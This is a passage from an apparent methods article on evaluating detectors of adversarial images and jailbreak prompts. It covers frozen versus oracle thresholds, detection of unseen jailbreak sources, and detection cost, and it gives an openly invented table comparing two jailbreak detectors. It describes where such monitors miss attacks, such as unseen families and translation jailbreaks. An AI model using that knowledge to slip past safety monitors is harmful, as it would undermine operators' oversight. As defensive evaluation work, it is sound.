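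For LID at the greatest attack strength, the effects of sharing a threshold and of the all-attacks rule can be separated using the FPR needed to catch 95% of attacks. The separate tests gave FPRs of 58.5%, 54.7%, 32.6% and 63.3%, an average of 52.3%. The combined test gave 92.5%, about 40 points higher. If the harmless images scored the same in every test, one threshold that caught at least 95% of each attack would have an FPR of 63.3%, the highest of the four. Sharing a threshold therefore accounts for 11 points of the increase, and the all-attacks rule accounts for most of the other 29.

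Sharing a threshold does not affect the AUROC. When the harmless scores stay the same, the AUROC for several pooled attacks is a weighted average of the separate ones. The drop in the table therefore comes from the all-attacks rule, apart from a smaller effect of which images are counted. This smaller effect is visible in FS, whose combined AUROC is higher than its AUROC for Gini impurity alone. The separate test excludes images on which the Gini attack failed, but the combined test includes them if another attack succeeded, and FS detects the other attacks easily.

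The all-attacks rule gets harder to pass as evaluators add attacks. If a detector catches each attack 90% of the time, and its misses are independent, it catches all four versions of an image 66% of the time and all 13 versions, the number in one of the MEAD tests, 25% of the time. The rule is appropriate when an attacker can privately test many versions to find one that gets through. It is too harsh when the attacker has to test them on the live service, because an operator can block the sender after the first alarm.

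MEAD doesn't fix the threshold in advance either, because both of its measures use the labelled test data.

### Frozen thresholds and unseen jailbreaks

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) applies a strict version of the frozen threshold. Its detectors monitor a stream of attack prompts and raise an alarm if the prompts no longer come from any known source, meaning a known attack method used on a particular chatbot. They don't judge whether a prompt is an attack.

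The Persist-3 detector measures how unusual the chatbot's internal activity is for each known source. It averages this measure over the last ten prompts and uses the average for the source that fits best. It raises an alarm if that average stays above the threshold for three prompts in a row. Another detector, SR-DKW, accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four chatbots. In each of 330 set-ups, they left out one source and chose the threshold using only streams from the others. The threshold had to limit alarms to at most 1% of validation streams from a single known source and at most 5% of those that switched from one known source to another. They then froze every setting and tested streams of 1,000 prompts that switched to the left-out source halfway through.

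Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches to an unseen source and SR-DKW detected 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of the 1,835 streams from a single known source. SR-RAW, a variant that omits a statistical correction, detected 72.0% of the switches but raised eight alarms on those streams. All three stayed within the limits, but without a comparison at equal false alarm rates, it's unclear how much of SR-RAW's lead comes from the extra alarms.

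These false alarms aren't comparable with other FPRs in this subject, because every stream consisted of attacks. The experiment doesn't measure how often the detectors would flag harmless users.

The confidence intervals are wide, at 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW. Qian and colleagues calculated them by resampling the left-out sources. This is the right choice for a claim about new attacks, because we would learn little about a twelfth method from thousands of extra prompts from the same eleven. When they repeated the procedure on a second random split of the same prompts, the threshold changed only from 2.386 to 2.374, and Persist-3 detected 41.4% of the switches.

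How much an attack differs from known ones matters as much as whether the detector has seen it. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between the left-out prompts' scores and those of the nearest known source. Leaving out one attack is therefore a weak test if a similar one stays in the tuning data, so evaluators should leave out whole families of attacks.

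### Actual and minimum detection cost

Speaker recognition systems decide whether two recordings are of the same person, and NIST has run public evaluations of them since the 1990s. These report two costs, which separate the quality of the scores from the quality of the threshold. For attack detection, with π as the share of inputs that are attacks, the cost at a threshold θ is

cost(θ) = cost of a miss × π × miss rate(θ) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − π) × FPR(θ)

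The actual cost is the cost at the threshold fixed before the test. The minimum cost is the lowest cost that any threshold could have given on the same data, so it uses an oracle threshold. Both costs use the same scores, inputs and weights, so the gap between them can come only from the threshold.

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks and a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. The cost is then proportional to the sum of the two error rates. At its old threshold, Zhou and Wang's fake-speech detector rejected 78.7% of genuine speech in the new collection and missed 0.3% of fakes, so its actual cost is 79.0 points. At the threshold where both error rates were 11.2%, the cost would have been 22.4 points, so the minimum cost is at most 22.4. At least 56.6 of the 79.0 points therefore come from a badly placed threshold.

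An evaluator with several attacks can split the combined error further. The table uses the earlier example of ten harmless inputs and two attacks, A and B, where the combined error is again the FPR plus the miss rate.

| Threshold | Cost for attack A | Cost for attack B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the operator had frozen the threshold at 0.5, the actual cost would have been 45. The best single threshold gives 40, so poor placement accounts for five points. A separate threshold for each attack would give 0 for A and 40 for B, an average of 20. Using one threshold for both attacks therefore adds another 20 points, and the remaining 20 come from scores that don't fully separate attack B from harmless inputs. A paper that reported only the separate minimum costs would omit more than half of the actual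 cost.

Like any oracle result, the minimum cost is slightly too low because its threshold is chosen on the test data. The gap therefore slightly overstates the loss when the test set is small.

### A protocol for comparing detectors

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these rules:

1. Choose the target FPR from the number of false alarms that users could tolerate, before looking at any test scores.
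2. Divide the harmless data into separate sets for tuning, calibration and testing. Keep all the data from one person or source in the same set.
3. Tune each detector's settings without the attack families in the test.
4. Set each detector's threshold on the calibration set, then freeze it.
5. Run the test once. Report the realised FPR and the detection rate for each attack family.
6. Add a comparison at equal FPRs on the test data, and label it as a diagnostic.
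7. Give an interval for every rate, and publish the counts.

For backdoored models, evaluators can fix the method of calculating the threshold instead of its value, as long as an operator could apply the same method to clean inputs.

The table gives invented results for two jailbreak detectors, P and Q. The evaluator set both thresholds for an FPR of 1% on 5,000 harmless prompts from one month. The evaluator then tested the detectors on 5,000 harmless prompts from the next month and 200 prompts from each of three attack families. Brackets show 95% intervals.

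| Result | Realised FPR | Added text | Role-play | Translation | Average detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, frozen threshold | 1.2% (0.9–1.5) | 90% (85–93) | 70% (63–76) | 20% (15–26) | 60.0% |
| Q, frozen threshold | 2.2% (1.8–2.6) | 93% (89–96) | 76% (70–81) | 22% (17–28) | 63.7% |
| Q, diagnostic at P's FPR | 1.2%, set on test data | 86% (81–90) | 63% (56–69) | 15% (11–21) | 54.7% |

Based on the first two rows, an operator who follows the procedure should expect Q to catch slightly more attacks than P and raise nearly twice as many false alarms. The diagnostic shows that Q's lead came from a looser threshold, because when Q flags only as many harmless prompts as P, it catches fewer attacks from every family. Cui and colleagues used a diagnostic like this for NormDetect.

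Chance is also unlikely to explain how far Q's realised FPR is above 1%, because with this many prompts the gap between target and realised rate has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Q's scores on harmless prompts probably changed between months, and Q will need recalibrating more often than P.

The translation results give reason for concern about both detectors that the averages would hide. The intervals for P and Q overlap there, but the evaluator should judge the difference using an interval calculated from the prompt-by-prompt differences, which would be more precise because both detectors scored the same prompts. The intervals also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 200 translations came from only five basic requests, the true uncertainty would be much larger.

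### Objections

A frozen threshold can make a detector with good scores look bad if the cut-off is poor. That loss belongs in the forecast because an operator who chose the same cut-off would also suffer it. The diagnostic lets readers judge the scores separately. This objection to freezing the threshold is stronger when the evaluator is responsible for the poor cut-off, as *PIDS-Bench* may have been by leaving the outside detectors at 0.5.

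Authors can also pick a flattering operating point. Heusch and colleagues set their thresholds for 1% false rejections and Fang and colleagues for 10%, and the method allows an author to try both and publish the better result. Fixing the target before the test helps only if readers can check that the author did so. A public benchmark can set one target for everyone, or require results at several, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with a separate frozen threshold for each.

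An author could still choose unusually easy calibration prompts, which would lower the threshold and raise the detection rate. This would also push the realised FPR above the target, as long as the harmless test prompts come from the kind of traffic the detector is meant for. Publishing the scores of all the harmless inputs would let readers set their own thresholds and see how much the author's choice mattered.

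Users' costs differ too, so no single target suits everyone. Speaker recognition has a partial answer. If a detector's score is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common such an input is among attacks than among harmless inputs, each user can calculate the cheapest threshold:

threshold = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − π) ÷ π

If one input in 10,000 is an attack and a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the user should flag inputs with a likelihood ratio above about 100. If false alarms are ten times as harmful to another user, that user's threshold should be about 1,000. Both users can set their thresholds without seeing the test data, but they need accurate likelihood ratios, which a developer can estimate only from examples of attacks. The ratios may be badly wrong for an unknown attack, whereas the Neyman-Pearson approach requires only a tolerable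 FPR and examples of harmless inputs.
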